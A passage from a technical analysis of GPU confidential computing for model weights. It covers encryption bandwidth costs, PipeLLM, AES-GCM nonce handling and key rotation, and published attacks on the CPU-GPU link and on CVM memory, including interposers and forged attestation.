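Only the GPU end can handle the encryption in dedicated hardware. Its copy engine has AES hardware, and published tests show no sign that this hardware slows the link. On the CPU side, a core has to run OpenSSL's code. The AES instructions make that code much faster, so "hardware-accelerated" is a fair description, but a program still has to load the data, issue the instructions in the right order and store the result. A proof would have to cover that program.

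The measured speeds also rule out the stronger reading. A copy over PCIe 5.0 runs at about 55 GB/s without confidential computing, while a single program normally gets 3 to 15 GB/s with it.

### How much bandwidth the encryption costs

Each row in this table compares copies from the host to one GPU with confidential computing off and on.

| Study | GPU | Off (GB/s) | On (GB/s) |
|---|---|---|---|
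| Tan and colleagues | H100 | 55.3 | 5.8 |
| Yin and Wang | H200 | 55.3 | 10.0 |
| Yin and Wang | B300 | 55.5 | 11.3 |
| Verma and Drean, pinned memory | B300 | 55.7 | 4–11 |
| Verma and Drean, pageable memory | B300 | 19.2 | 15.0 |
| Asad and Grunseid | B200 | 51.6 | 3.5 |

Yang and colleagues measured a peak of 3.03 GB/s on an H100 NVL with Intel TDX, the lowest maximum in any of the studies. They fixed the CPU's clock at 2.1 GHz to keep the measurements steady, and one core of that machine could encrypt at only 3.36 GB/s. Asad and Grunseid's 3.5 GB/s is harder to explain, because they measure about 10 GB/s on the same server elsewhere in the same paper.

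Verma and Drean work at Tinfoil, which sells confidential inference. Yin and Wang are at Phala, and Asad and Grunseid are at Confidential.ai, both also in the confidential computing business. All three companies have a reason to want small losses, but the bandwidth losses they report are about as large as those the university groups found, so I see little sign of bias in this measurement. A bigger weakness is that many of the figures come from single runs. Yin and Wang had a B300 for a limited time and have since returned it.

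The operating system may move pageable host memory, so the GPU can't safely read it directly. Pinned memory stays in place, so the copy engine can fetch from it by DMA, and programmers use it for faster transfers. Under confidential computing this advantage disappears, because the GPU can't read the CVM's private memory whether it is pinned or pageable. Yang and colleagues found almost the same speed for both on the H100, and concluded that the driver handles pinned memory through its mechanism for pageable memory. On the B300, Verma and Drean found pinned memory slower than pageable. Their best guess is that NVIDIA hasn't optimised the pinned path, but they say only NVIDIA could confirm this.

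### Why one core sets the pace

Asad and Grunseid found that OpenSSL used about 77% of one CPU core during large copies at 9.6 GB/s. Their CPU could encrypt at most 13.9 GB/s per core, so the link ran at roughly 70% of one core's maximum. Throughput was 10.2 GB/s with either one or four threads, and fell to 5.4 GB/s with sixteen. They concluded that the only way to encrypt faster is to spread the work over more GPUs.

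Yin and Wang's results suggest that the conclusion about needing more GPUs is wrong. They also found that extra parallelism inside one CUDA context (roughly one program's private session with the GPU) did not increase bandwidth. But opening more contexts on the same GPU raised it from about 5 GB/s with one context to 35 GB/s with 24 on an RTX PRO 6000. On the B300, several processes together reached 34 GB/s. Asad and Grunseid had varied the number of threads within a single context, so the two sets of measurements agree.

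The two papers also disagree about the cause. Yin and Wang blame the small number of secure copy channels that each context gets, and note that turning off only the widest vector instructions in OpenSSL reduced performance by just 3.4%. NVIDIA's guide mentions a system-wide limit on secure copy channels, which caps the number of contexts. Both causes could be real. The channels are probably the limit when many contexts run at once, but with one context, a core that spends 77% of its time encrypting can't go much faster without a faster cipher.

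The speed of any verified replacement would therefore matter. If OpenSSL takes 77% of the copy time and a replacement ran at half its speed, the copy would slow from 9.6 GB/s to about 5.4 GB/s.

### Loading a terabyte

Verma and Drean mention loading a terabyte of weights at startup as a case where bandwidth matters. The arithmetic for 1,000 GB over a single link, using their B300 speeds, is simple:

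| Path | Speed | Time |
|---|---|---|
| No confidential computing, pinned | 55.7 GB/s | 18 s |
| Confidential, pageable | 15 GB/s | 67 s |
| Confidential, pinned, best case | 11 GB/s | 91 s |
| Confidential, pinned, worst case | 4 GB/s | 250 s |

A terabyte model would need at least four B300s. On an eight-GPU server, each GPU would load 125 GB over its own link. If the CPU and the disks could keep all eight links busy, the worst-case load time would fall to about 31 seconds.

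The software that loads the model can matter more than the speed of the link. Yin and Wang loaded GPT-OSS-120B, an open model with 59 GiB of weight files, onto a confidential B300. The default loader took 287 seconds, or 0.2 GB/s. They then spread the copying over eight CUDA contexts, which they created in advance because setting up eight takes 5.2 seconds and closing them another 3.9. The load time fell to 8.4 seconds. Encryption was on in both runs, so most of the 287 seconds came from how the default loader used the link. The 34-fold difference is between two loaders. Yin and Wang attribute it to confidential computing, but their loading table has no run with confidential computing switched off.

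### After the weights have arrived

Once the weights are loaded, confidential computing barely slows the GPU's arithmetic. Yin and Wang found that matrix multiplication on a confidential B300 ran at 99.8% of its normal speed. Serving a model still gets slower, by widely varying amounts. Asad and Grunseid report slowdowns of 1 to 3% for a well-configured system and 30 to 40% for standard software. Yin and Wang saw throughput fall by 13 to 27% on most of their generation workloads. Verma and Drean found that delays between output tokens rose by about 1% with software NVIDIA had tuned, around 30% with untuned software under heavy load, and more than 100% when the untuned software served one request at a time.

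Most of the slowdown has little to do with the weights. A language model produces one token at a time, and after each one the CPU reads back a tiny result from the GPU. Normally the CPU queues that copy and prepares the next step without waiting. Under confidential computing, the copy call doesn't return until the data has passed through the bounce buffer and the CPU has decrypted it, so the GPU sits idle. Verma and Drean explain how tuned software avoids the wait by giving the copy to a separate thread.

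A cruder fix is to stop the inference server vLLM from overlapping these copies with other work, as it does by default. Under confidential computing, the overlap adds overhead for no gain. When Yin and Wang switched it off, throughput on a 27-billion-parameter model rose from 3,550 to 4,104 tokens per second, compared with 4,522 without confidential computing.

Sending commands to the GPU is the other recurring source of delay. In Asad and Grunseid's test, starting one program on the GPU took 3.5 microseconds without confidential computing and 15.7 with it, and a model may start hundreds of programs for each token. Recording a sequence of these starts and replaying it with one command removes most of the added delay.

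Asad and Grunseid report that OpenSSL itself used only 0.5% of CPU time while a model generated text with such recordings. A slower verified cipher would therefore lengthen startup but hardly affect an ordinary chatbot afterwards.

Training has a higher overhead. Asad and Grunseid found 10 to 13% on eight B200s, which they attribute to encrypted traffic between GPUs. Verma and Drean found 18 to 32% across H200 and B300 servers.

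### PipeLLM and encryption in advance

The exception is a model that doesn't fit in GPU memory, because then the program has to keep sending weights across the link. Tan and colleagues ran OPT-66B, an open model that needs 132 GB, on an H100 with 80 GB. Turning on confidential computing cut its throughput by up to 88.2%. The GPU spent most of its time waiting for a CPU core to encrypt the next layer.

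PipeLLM encrypts the next layer before the program requests it. The order is usually predictable because a model runs its layers in sequence and then starts again. PipeLLM predicts the next block from the copies it observes and encrypts it while the GPU is still working on the current one. When the request arrives, PipeLLM supplies the finished ciphertext in place of OpenSSL's output. The application needs no changes.

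The GPU decrypts each block with the nonce from its own counter, so to encrypt a block in advance, PipeLLM has to predict both the block and its place in the sequence. Small copies that PipeLLM doesn't try to predict also advance the counter, so it chooses a slightly higher nonce to allow for them.

Suppose the counter is at 1, and PipeLLM has encrypted block A with nonce 1 and block B with nonce 3. The program asks for B first, so PipeLLM holds that request until the program asks for A. It then sends A, which moves the counter to 2, and a one-byte dummy copy, which moves it to 3, so B can go. Reordering is safe because the program doesn't depend on the order of copies until it reaches a synchronisation point. If PipeLLM predicted too low a nonce for a block and the counter has already passed it, PipeLLM must discard the ciphertext and encrypt the block again.

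PipeLLM must also make sure that the data hasn't changed since it was encrypted. Comparing gigabytes of memory would be too slow, so it removes the program's permission to write to those pages. Any attempt to change them then triggers a fault, which signals that the ciphertext is out of date. PipeLLM does something similar for data leaving the GPU, letting the copy return before decryption and blocking access to the destination until the plaintext is ready.

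With PipeLLM, throughput fell by less than 19.6% for models of 13 to 175 billion parameters. PipeLLM helps less when a model is first loaded, because the GPU has no computation to overlap with the encryption.

PipeLLM's performance optimizations also create security risks. When PipeLLM discards a wrong guess, it has already encrypted one block under a nonce that it will soon use for another. The host must never see both ciphertexts, so PipeLLM keeps unused ciphertext in the CVM's private memory and moves it to the bounce buffer only after confirming the guess. This prevents it from encrypting directly into shared memory, as CUDA does. Tan and colleagues acknowledge that PipeLLM also adds new side channels.

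## Nonces, key limits and key rotation

PipeLLM has to guess nonces because the GPU accepts each piece of data only if it was encrypted with the next nonce in the GPU's own count. The count also prevents nonce reuse, and AES-GCM stops being safe as soon as a nonce is reused with the same key.

### The two equations

AES by itself scrambles one 16-byte block under a key. Write *E*(*K*, *X*) for the result of scrambling block *X* under key *K*. GCM never feeds the message itself to AES. It cuts the message into 16-byte blocks *P*₁ to *P*ₙ, scrambles a series of counter values, and combines each result with one block by exclusive-or:

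*C*ᵢ = *P*ᵢ ⊕ *E*(*K*, *N* ‖ *i* + 1)

Here *N* is the 96-bit nonce, and ‖ appends a 32-bit block number to fill a 128-bit block. Data blocks start at number 2 because GCM uses number 1 for the tag.

To compute the tag, GCM first scrambles a block of zeros to get *H* = *E*(*K*, 0). This value depends only on the key and must stay secret. If the message has no extra unencrypted data attached, the tag is

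*T* = *C*₁·*H*ⁿ⁺¹ ⊕ *C*₂·*H*ⁿ ⊕ … ⊕ *C*ₙ·*H*² ⊕ *L*·*H* ⊕ *E*(*K*, *N* ‖ 1)

where *L* is a block that encodes the message's length. The multiplication takes place in a finite field of 2¹²⁸ elements, in which addition is exclusive-or and division works for everything except zero. The tag is thus a polynomial in *H*, and anyone can read its coefficients off the ciphertext. Only the last term, a mask that changes with the nonce, hides the polynomial's value.

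### What one repeat gives away

If the CVM encrypts two one-byte weights, 65 and 67, with the same nonce, both are combined with the same keystream byte.

| | Weight | Stream | Ciphertext |
|---|---|---|---|
| First message | 01000001 | 10110110 | 11110111 |
| Second message | 01000011 | 10110110 | 11110101 |
| Exclusive-or of the two | 00000010 | 00000000 | 00000010 |

The stream cancels out, so the host can compute the last row from the ciphertexts alone. It learns how the two weights differ without learning either one. If it already knows one of the messages, it can compute the other. This is plausible because a program also sends the GPU data that an outsider could guess, such as buffers of zeros or the weights of a public base model.

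The damage to the tags is worse. Suppose the two messages are one block each. They have the same length and the same mask, so both terms cancel:

*T* ⊕ *T*′ = (*C*₁ ⊕ *C*₁′)·*H*²

The host knows everything in this equation except *H*, so it can find *H* by dividing and taking the square root (each element of this field has exactly one). With longer messages, the host has to find the roots of a larger polynomial. A 517 KB piece, the average size that Asad and Grunseid measured, has about 32,000 blocks, so the polynomial has about that degree. Standard algorithms can find its roots, which usually leave only a few candidates for *H*. The host could use a second repeat to identify the correct one.

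*H* depends only on the key, so it is the same for every message under that key, including those with good nonces. The host can take any such message, compute the polynomial, and subtract it from the tag to get the mask. It can then change the ciphertext and compute a correct tag for the new version. Flipping a bit of ciphertext flips the same bit of plaintext, so the host could alter chosen bits of the weights as they cross the link, and the copy engine would accept them. Because channels on one copy engine share keys, a single faulty channel would expose all the others that use the same key.

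### How the two ends keep count

Each direction has its own key, so the CPU and the GPU can both be on message 7 without reusing a nonce under the same key. Gu and colleagues report that every channel keeps a separate nonce for each direction and increments it after each encryption or decryption.

NVIDIA's unified virtual memory (UVM) driver, one user of these channels, is open source. This kernel module moves memory pages between CPU and GPU when a program needs them, and it encrypts them itself. Weights that a program sends with cudaMemcpy instead go through the closed CUDA library, which may manage its nonces differently, but both kinds of transfer use the same copy engines.

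In the driver code that *机密计算* reproduces, the command that makes a copy engine decrypt a page gives the size and the addresses of the ciphertext, destination and tag. It includes no nonce, so the GPU has to use its own count. When the copy engine encrypts a page for the CPU, it writes its nonce to a dummy buffer supplied by the driver. The driver records the nonce it expects in its own kernel memory before sending the command, and later decrypts with that one. This matches Nertney and Mandakolathur's description, in which the receiver ignores any nonce that arrives with the data.

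If the host replays a message, the tag check fails because the GPU computes the mask for the next nonce in its own count. The check also fails after the host drops or reorders messages, because the sender's and GPU's counts no longer match.

### Dividing the nonces among channels

Two channels that share a key and both count up from 1 would repeat each other's nonces immediately. Something has to keep them apart.

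NVIDIA's (2024) release notes for the first full version of H100 confidential computing describe one 96-bit "deterministic" nonce for each virtual copy engine, but Gu and colleagues describe separate nonces for each channel. The driver's interface supports Gu and colleagues' description. DragonFly BSD's *nv uvm interface*, a copy of one of NVIDIA's header files, defines an encryption context that belongs to one secure channel and lasts as long as the channel does.

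A nonce under this design needs one part that differs between channels and another that counts messages. SP 800-38D, the US standard that defines GCM, allows this construction and calls the two parts the fixed field and the invocation field. NVIDIA's interface seems to follow it. One function "rotates" a channel's nonce on both the CPU and the GPU, and the driver may call it at any value of the message counter. Rotation can still fail because a counter would overflow, so there must be another counter besides the message counter. The simplest explanation is that the driver takes a new value from this other counter whenever a channel opens or rotates, and puts it in the fixed field. The nonce ranges then never overlap, provided the driver never issues the same value twice under one key. This logic is probably in the driver's key-management code, conf_compute_keystore.c, which NVIDIA publishes.

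The size of the message counter is less clear. A comment in the early driver code in *机密计算* describes a 64-bit counter whose overflow is "not supposed to happen". At 10 GB/s, with a new nonce for each 4 KB page, it would last about 240,000 years. But the 2024 release notes list nonce exhaustion as a known issue that crashes the application, a warning customers would not need if it took that long. A 32-bit message counter would explain the warning. At 10 GB/s, it would run out after 29 minutes (17.6 TB) with 4 KB pages, or about two and a half days with 517 KB pieces.

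### Overflow, errors and resets

When a counter is about to overflow, the functions in the header return an error instead of letting it wrap around to zero. According to NVIDIA's 2024 notes, transfers then fail and the customer has to restart the CVM. This is inconvenient, but the crash reveals nothing about the weights.

The UVM driver's encryption helper checks for that error only with an assertion, a developer's test that production builds often leave out. Without the assertion, the helper would return as though the encryption had worked. The bounce buffer would then probably hold stale data, which the GPU should reject because the tag wouldn't match.

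When data from the GPU has a bad tag, UVM records a fatal error from which it can't recover, and the driver stops. A comment beside the code refers to an open bug about handling such failures better. Stopping helps security because a forger gets only one guess if the first failure ends the session. A forger who doesn't know *H* has a chance of roughly *n*/2¹²⁸ of guessing a valid tag for a message of *n* blocks, which is about 2⁻¹¹³ for a 517 KB piece.

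On a reset, SEC2 deletes the session keys, and the next handshake produces new ones. The counters can then safely restart from the beginning because the repeated nonces are used with different keys.

### Why a proof of the cipher isn't enough

A correctness proof for AES-GCM takes the nonce as given, so it can't rule out a repeat.

The driver can be modeled as a state machine whose state includes every pair of key and nonce it has already used. Its steps include opening a channel, encrypting, rotating a nonce, closing a channel, replacing a key and resetting the GPU. A proof would have to show that no sequence of these steps, from any number of threads, leads the driver to encrypt twice with the same pair.

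The header file shows how much of this currently depends on the programmers who call the functions:

- Two threads must not use one context at the same time, or both could take the same nonce. The encryption functions don't prevent this themselves. The UVM driver does it by holding a lock around each call.
- Each nonce has a "freshness" bit that the encryption function clears after use, and a nonce without the bit produces an error. The version of the header in *机密计算* describes this as protection against non-malicious reuse. The bit is stored in the nonce structure that the caller holds, so a copy made before encryption would still look fresh.
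- The function that advances the counter accepts an increment of zero and marks the nonce it returns as fresh. Read literally, the header lets a caller request the same nonce twice and get it marked fresh both times.

None of these is a known bug. Each is a rule that a proof about OpenSSL's cipher would have nothing to do with.

Closing a channel destroys its context but not its key, which the next channel on that copy engine will use. The record of used nonce ranges therefore has to be kept after the channel closes.

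NVIDIA's *uvm conf computing*, another header file from the driver, gives the messages that report memory faults a 64-bit counter and a function that moves the CPU's count forward without decrypting anything. The driver presumably needs this function when it discards fault messages unread, because otherwise its count would fall behind the GPU's. Skipping forward is harmless, but a similar function on an encrypting channel would be dangerous if it could ever move the count backwards.

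Wi-Fi has already had this kind of failure. In 2017, researchers published the KRACK attack on WPA2, the protocol that protected most wireless networks. An attacker blocked one handshake message, which led the network to resend an earlier one. The victim's device then reinstalled the key it was already using and reset its nonce counter. Earlier proofs had correctly shown that the handshake kept the key secret, but they didn't model when a device installs a key or what happens to the counter.

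Cremers and colleagues used Tamarin to answer this sort of question about SPDM. Nobody has published a comparable analysis of the nonces on the CPU-GPU link, and the code that chooses the nonces for weights is in the closed CUDA library. That library passes its nonces to OpenSSL, so a tenant could modify OpenSSL to remember the nonces used under each key and refuse any repeats. Loading a 70 GB model takes about 135,000 nonces of 12 bytes each, which is less than 2 MB to store. This check would cover only the CPU's encryption, since the copy engine chooses its own nonces for data leaving the GPU.

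### How much data one key can protect

Even with perfect nonces, GCM has limits.

The block number has 32 bits, and GCM uses one value for the tag, so a message can have at most 2³² − 2 blocks, or about 69 GB. Beyond that, the block numbers would wrap around and the stream would repeat within the message. NVIDIA's driver interface accepts at most 2³² − 1 bytes per message, about 4.3 GB, so its callers can't reach GCM's limit. UVM's messages are one page long, and CUDA's pieces are thousands of times smaller than the driver's limit.

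The other limit concerns the total under one key. For a given key, AES turns different inputs into different outputs, and counter mode never uses an input twice, so no two blocks of the stream are ever equal. A truly random stream would occasionally contain two equal blocks. The difference is tiny at first and grows with the square of the amount of data. Among σ blocks there are about σ²/2 pairs, and each pair in a random stream would match with probability 2⁻¹²⁸. An attacker's advantage, meaning how much better than guessing it can tell the ciphertext from random data, is therefore at most about

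σ² / 2¹²⁹

One terabyte is 10¹² bytes, or 6.25 × 10¹⁰ (about 2³⁵·⁹) blocks of 16 bytes. Squaring the number of blocks and dividing by 2¹²⁹ gives about 2⁻⁵⁷. The other rows use the same calculation, and the last column assumes a steady 10 GB/s under a single key.

| Data under one key | Blocks | Attacker's advantage, at most | Time at 10 GB/s |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70 GB | 2³²·⁰ | 2⁻⁶⁵ | 7 seconds |
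| 1 TB | 2³⁵·⁹ | 2⁻⁵⁷ | 100 seconds |
| 12 TB | 2³⁹·⁵ | 2⁻⁵⁰ | 21 minutes |
| 1 PB | 2⁴⁵·⁸ | 2⁻³⁷ | 28 hours |
| 315 PB | 2⁵⁴·¹ | 2⁻²¹ | 1 year |

These numbers are less alarming than they may look. Even 2⁻³⁷ is about one chance in 137 billion. If AES has no weakness, the bound applies to every attack on confidentiality, from noticing a faint statistical pattern to recovering the plaintext, and noticing the pattern is far easier. A pair of blocks reveals only one value that the exclusive-or of their plaintexts can't have.

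A server that loads its weights once and then answers requests will stay near the top of the table. A system that keeps swapping weights in and out of GPU memory, as in the tests of PipeLLM, could transfer more than 12 TB within an hour. Spreading the traffic over several copy engines helps because each has its own keys. If the data is divided evenly over eight keys, the eight bounds add up to one eighth of what the bound would be if one key encrypted all the data.

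### Replacing keys before they wear out

The first full release, in February 2024, could not replace keys in a running CVM. In its notes, NVIDIA promised confidentiality "up to the limits of the NIST SP800-38D AES-GCM standard", after which the customer had to restart the virtual machine. NVIDIA also warned that someone with superuser or physical access to the host, the assumed attacker in confidential computing, could record ciphertext and try to break it.

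SP 800-38D gives little guidance on when to restart. It limits the length of a message and allows at most 2³² messages under one key, but the second limit doesn't apply to systems that, like NVIDIA's, use only deterministic 96-bit nonces. NVIDIA therefore told customers to read the research on how AES keys wear out, linked to a 2012 paper on GCM's security, and left them to decide how large an attacker's advantage to accept. NIST has decided to revise the 2007 standard.

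Restarting is a slow way to get new keys because the customer has to relaunch the CVM, repeat the handshake and attestation, and reload the whole model across the link.

Later software can replace keys while the CVM runs, which NVIDIA calls key rotation. *Confidential Computing definitions*, in NVIDIA's GPU management library documentation, lists functions that read and set a rotation threshold. The threshold is an attacker's advantage, with a fixed minimum and maximum, rather than a number of bytes. If the driver converts it with the bound above, a threshold of 2⁻⁵⁰ means new keys after about 12 TB, and 2⁻⁶⁰ means new keys after about 390 GB. Making the threshold about a thousand times stricter cuts the data allowance only by a factor of 32, because the bound depends on the square of the amount of data.

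Rotation can't repeat the SPDM handshake, since a new session requires a GPU reset. Both ends presumably derive the new keys from a secret they already share. If so, rotation limits how much each key is used, but it may not help against somebody who has stolen that secret.

Key rotation also adds steps to the state machine. Both ends have to switch keys at the same point in the traffic, because the GPU can't use a new key to decrypt a message that the CPU encrypted under the old one. The most dangerous mistake would be to reset the counters on a channel whose key hasn't changed, as the devices did in the Wi-Fi attack. The header requires a channel to be idle before the driver rotates its nonces, and replacing a key would need at least as much care, since several channels share it. NVIDIA's *CUpti_ActivityConfidentialComputeRotation* documents a profiler record with the channel's number and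 a timestamp for each stage of a rotation. The record suggests that rotation proceeds in stages on each channel and can take long enough to affect performance.

As of NVIDIA's August 2025 release notes for driver 580, key rotation was available only on some hardware. NVIDIA limited its warning about nonce exhaustion to Hopper's Protected PCIe mode, which joins eight GPUs for large models and did not have rotation. It advised customers to rotate keys often "in supported modes" and described rotation as "not currently supported" in the single-GPU modes of the B200 and the RTX PRO 6000. That leaves Hopper's single-GPU mode as the one that had rotation.

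The newer chips therefore had the older limitation, although they're likely to carry more data. NVIDIA has since released driver 595, which Asad and Grunseid used on their B200, but a Blackwell customer should check the notes for the exact driver and mode before relying on rotation. Without rotation, the customer has to track how much data has crossed the link and restart the CVM before the key reaches its limit. With a ceiling of 2⁻⁵⁰ and traffic under one key, a system that constantly swaps weights could need a restart every 21 minutes, while a server that loads 70 GB and then exchanges only short prompts and answers could run for years.

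## Attacks that need no flaw in the encryption code

Even if the cipher is perfect and no nonce repeats, an attacker can study the commands that travel alongside the weights, or break into the confidential VM, where the weights are in plaintext.

### Six paths across the link

Gu and colleagues, six researchers at IBM and two at Ohio State University, looked at what else crosses between a CVM and an H100. Their server had two AMD EPYC processors with SEV-SNP enabled and eight H100s, and they gave each CVM they tested one GPU. They added logging code to NVIDIA's two open drivers, dumped the shared memory from the hypervisor to see it as a hostile host would, and found six paths that this other traffic takes.

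*Calls to the GSP.* The kernel driver controls the GPU mostly by sending commands to the firmware on the GSP. Gu and colleagues used NVIDIA's development kit to name 1,588 types of command. The driver encrypts the contents of each call and the GSP encrypts its answers, but the data used to manage the calls stays in plaintext, including a table of memory addresses, the pointers that mark the next queue entry, and a header on each entry with its sequence number and length. The host can therefore follow calls as they happen, and the researchers say that an unusually long entry is enough to infer the type of call with high accuracy.

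The driver also uses the GSP to move small blocks of data. The researchers logged all 4,394 of these transfers over the life of one CVM, 453 reads and 3,941 writes. Transfers of 8 to 256 bytes all took about the same time, because the call itself took up most of it. Transfers of 4,096 bytes took distinctly longer, so an attacker who can time the calls can tell large transfers from small ones.

*Memory faults.* The researchers wrote a CUDA program that deliberately accessed memory it shouldn't. The GSP encrypted the resulting fault reports. The host could see only a pointer that advances with each new report, and faults are rare enough that this reveals little.

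*Unified virtual memory.* The UVM driver uses 16 pairs of protected channels. To create them, it sends commands to SEC2 through a separate start-up channel. It signs these commands but doesn't encrypt them, because they are standard instructions that contain no secrets. The start-up channel's queue pointers and completion signals have no protection. Once the 16 pairs exist, the driver encrypts the commands it sends through them, and the GPU encrypts its completion signals.

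*Memory scrubbing.* When the driver frees GPU memory, SEC2 overwrites it with zeros. The driver also signs the scrubbing commands without encrypting them, so the host can watch memory being freed. SEC2 then sends an unprotected signal to report that it has finished, and the host can alter that signal.

The weights reach the GPU through CUDA, the path the researchers could say least about. A CUDA program sends the GPU five kinds of data: user data such as weights, the program code, its arguments, a launch configuration, and command queues. Beyond the CUDA library's calls to OpenSSL, the researchers could only reason about how the library protects the smaller items. They suggested that SEC2 probably fetches and decrypts them.

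They also tested the GPU's control registers, the small storage cells through which software configures the chip. A program on the host read the whole 16 MB register space in about 4.2 million reads. About 333,000 fields (7.94%) returned a non-zero value with confidential computing off, and 1,042 still did with it on. NVIDIA doesn't document what most of its registers do, so nobody outside the company can say whether those 1,042 matter. They tested only reads, so the results don't show whether the host can write to any of them.

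### What the researchers inferred

The plaintext, the timing difference and the readable registers are observations. The attacks that might follow from them are mostly inferences.

| Path | Attack the researchers think possible | Fix they propose |
|---|---|---|
| GSP calls | Change the queue pointers to reorder, repeat or skip calls | Encrypt the bookkeeping as well as the contents |
| GSP memory transfers | Infer transfer sizes from timing | Make every call take the same time, or add random delays |
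| Memory faults | Count faults | None |
| Unified virtual memory | Point SEC2 at a queue of the attacker's own commands | Encrypt the start-up channel's pointers and signals |
| Memory scrubbing | Watch scrubbing, and falsify completion signals | Stronger protection for the channel |
| CUDA | Unknown | None |
| Control registers | Unknown | NVIDIA should explain what the readable registers do |

Some of these attacks would probably achieve little. Gu and colleagues point out that SEC2 checks signatures, so it should reject commands that the attacker wrote. If the GSP counts messages the way the copy engines do, a repeated or reordered call would fail its tag check. That would stall the driver, which the host can already do by cutting the power.

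The scrubbing signal is more worrying because a host that falsified it might get the driver to reuse memory that SEC2 hadn't yet cleared. But that memory would belong to the same CVM, and a GPU reset wipes it before another tenant arrives, so the attack would most likely affect programs that rely on separation between users inside one CVM.

That signal may also be hard to fix because SEC2 can't encrypt, and the researchers don't know why NVIDIA designed it that way. Copy engines can encrypt their completion signals, so NVIDIA could perhaps give them part of the job. The driver already derives a second scrubbing key that it never uses, which the researchers take as a hint that NVIDIA plans to encrypt the commands.

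Gu and colleagues reported all this to NVIDIA's product security team. Their paper mentions no reply.

None of the leaks exposed any model weights. In their conference slides, the researchers conclude that GPU confidential computing "secures bulk data, but not always the context around it". The context is of fairly little use to somebody trying to steal a model. It might help them work out the model's architecture, although encryption makes that harder than in the earlier bus-snooping attacks. The host can estimate the model's size without any of these leaks, because AES-GCM ciphertext is as long as the plaintext, so 70 GB of weights appears as 70 GB of traffic.

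### Weaker encryption in the CVM's own memory

The CVM is a better target because it holds both the plaintext weights and the session keys. Its memory also has weaker encryption than the link. TDX and SEV-SNP encrypt it with a cipher mode that has no nonce, so the same 16 bytes written to the same address always produce the same ciphertext. The processor also cannot check that memory holds the latest value written there, a property called freshness.

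Intel's older Software Guard Extensions (SGX), which protects individual programs rather than whole virtual machines, used stronger memory encryption on PCs. According to *TEE.fail* (Chuang, Seto and colleagues, 2026), Intel gave up the stronger encryption on servers to raise the amount of protected memory from 512 MB to 1 TB.

An attacker who can read the signals between the processor and its memory can recognise repeated values, and one who can interfere with those signals can leave old data in place.

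### Interposers on the memory bus

Three attacks in about a year used a memory interposer, a small circuit board that fits between a memory module and the motherboard. The Belgian university KU Leuven announced one of them, Battering RAM, in 2025 and said the board cost less than 50 euros. The attack worked only on DDR4, the previous generation of server memory.

TEE.fail, which researchers at Georgia Tech and Purdue disclosed in October 2025, works on DDR5, the memory in current servers. The attack reads memory traffic without altering it. Chuang and colleagues built their setup for under $1,000 from second-hand equipment, whereas earlier work had put the cost at about $170,000. The attacker must also control the operating system to place the data they want on the one memory channel that the equipment can monitor.

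Researchers recovered the key used to authenticate attestation reports from an Intel server whose attestation status was fully up to date. With it they could sign a TDX or SGX report for software running without any protection. On AMD's recent Zen 5 processors, they recovered signing keys from OpenSSL inside a CVM. OpenSSL's signing code has secret-independent timing, but the researchers watched the encrypted values it read and wrote, and recognised repeats. Proving that a new cipher has secret-independent timing would not rule out this attack.

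The technique works best on data with few possible values, which the attacker can list in a dictionary. A session key is 32 random bytes, so an attacker couldn't recover it from its ciphertext alone. The same is true of most model weights. Someone using TEE.fail to steal a model would probably attack attestation instead.

DDRop, an attack from September 2026, uses an interposer board to discard selected writes to memory, so the old data stays in place and still decrypts correctly. De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues (2026) list $159 of parts in *DDRop* and say that someone can install the board in minutes. After that, the attack needs only software. The Hacker News' *New DDRop Attack Breaks Intel TDX and AMD SEV-SNP Confidential Computing* (2026) reports that the researchers call it the first interposer attack to break the integrity of an up-to-date TDX system, where earlier ones only read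 data.

On TDX, De Meulemeester and colleagues switched another customer's CVM into debug mode, copied its memory out in plaintext, and then restored it. The victim kept running, and its attestation status did not change. If someone did this while a model was loading, the copy would contain the weights and session keys. They also gave their own backdoored CVM the launch measurement of a trusted one, and it passed remote attestation.

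TDX has an optional mode with cryptographic integrity checks on memory. This mode prevents the attack on someone else's CVM but not the forged measurement, so a model owner who insists on it could still send the file key to an impostor. DDRop interferes with protected machines on AMD, but the researchers demonstrated the forged reports only on Intel.

### Borrowed GPU attestation

Chuang and colleagues also tested how a forged CPU report affects GPU attestation. They used dstack, a toolkit for running applications under TDX from Phala, the company where Yin and Wang work. They presented an NVIDIA attestation from a different computer as if it were their own. Two applications, one of them a front end for a language model, passed the NVIDIA check while running without any TEE.

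The GPU's signature in this attack is genuine. But the verifier normally runs in the CVM, and it must check that the GPU that signed the GPU report is the one at the other end of the encrypted link. If the CPU's report is forged, the owner has no reason to believe that this check took place.

Forged attestation is worse for the owner of a 70 GB weight file than a leak on the link between CPU and GPU. The operator already has the encrypted file on disk, and can use a forged CPU report and a borrowed GPU report to request the file key from the owner's key server and decrypt the whole file offline. The operator needs no session key and never has to send the weights to a GPU.

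A related weakness affects attested TLS, which combines a secure web connection with an attestation report. SC Media's *Confidential computing’s remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw* (2026) summarises research on it led by Muhammad Usama Sardar of TU Dresden. An attacker can divert the connection to a compromised machine, so that the client checks a genuine server and then encrypts its data to a malicious one. The researchers tried seven ways of tying the report to the connection, and none prevented this. The problem affects Meta's Private Processing system for WhatsApp, among others. A weight owner's key server may also be exposed, depending on how it delivers the key.

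### How Intel and AMD answered

Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) lists the affected processors, from fourth-generation Xeon to Xeon 6, and repeats that such physical attacks are out of scope. Chuang and colleagues add that, according to Intel, a microcode update can't change the memory encryption engine, so the affected chips will remain vulnerable. AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) says that the company plans no mitigation because it also considers these attacks out of scope. AMD gave the same answer in *SEV-SNP Physical Memory Aliasing*, which responded to a report by De Meulemeester and others.

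In NVIDIA's threat model, Nertney and Mandakolathur count interposers among the basic physical attacks that GPU confidential computing should resist. Neither CPU vendor offers this protection on the CPU's memory bus, but a tenant who reads only NVIDIA's threat model would expect it there.

Chuang and colleagues report that several blockchain projects now verify that the hardware sits in a known cloud data centre, or are building lists of individual processors they trust. These checks work against a hobbyist with a server at home but do less against a technician in the data centre. De Meulemeester and colleagues list the technician as one case, along with tampering during delivery and access compelled by law enforcement.

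### Breaking the CVM with software alone

Software attacks do fall within the vendors' threat models, and the vendors usually patch them.

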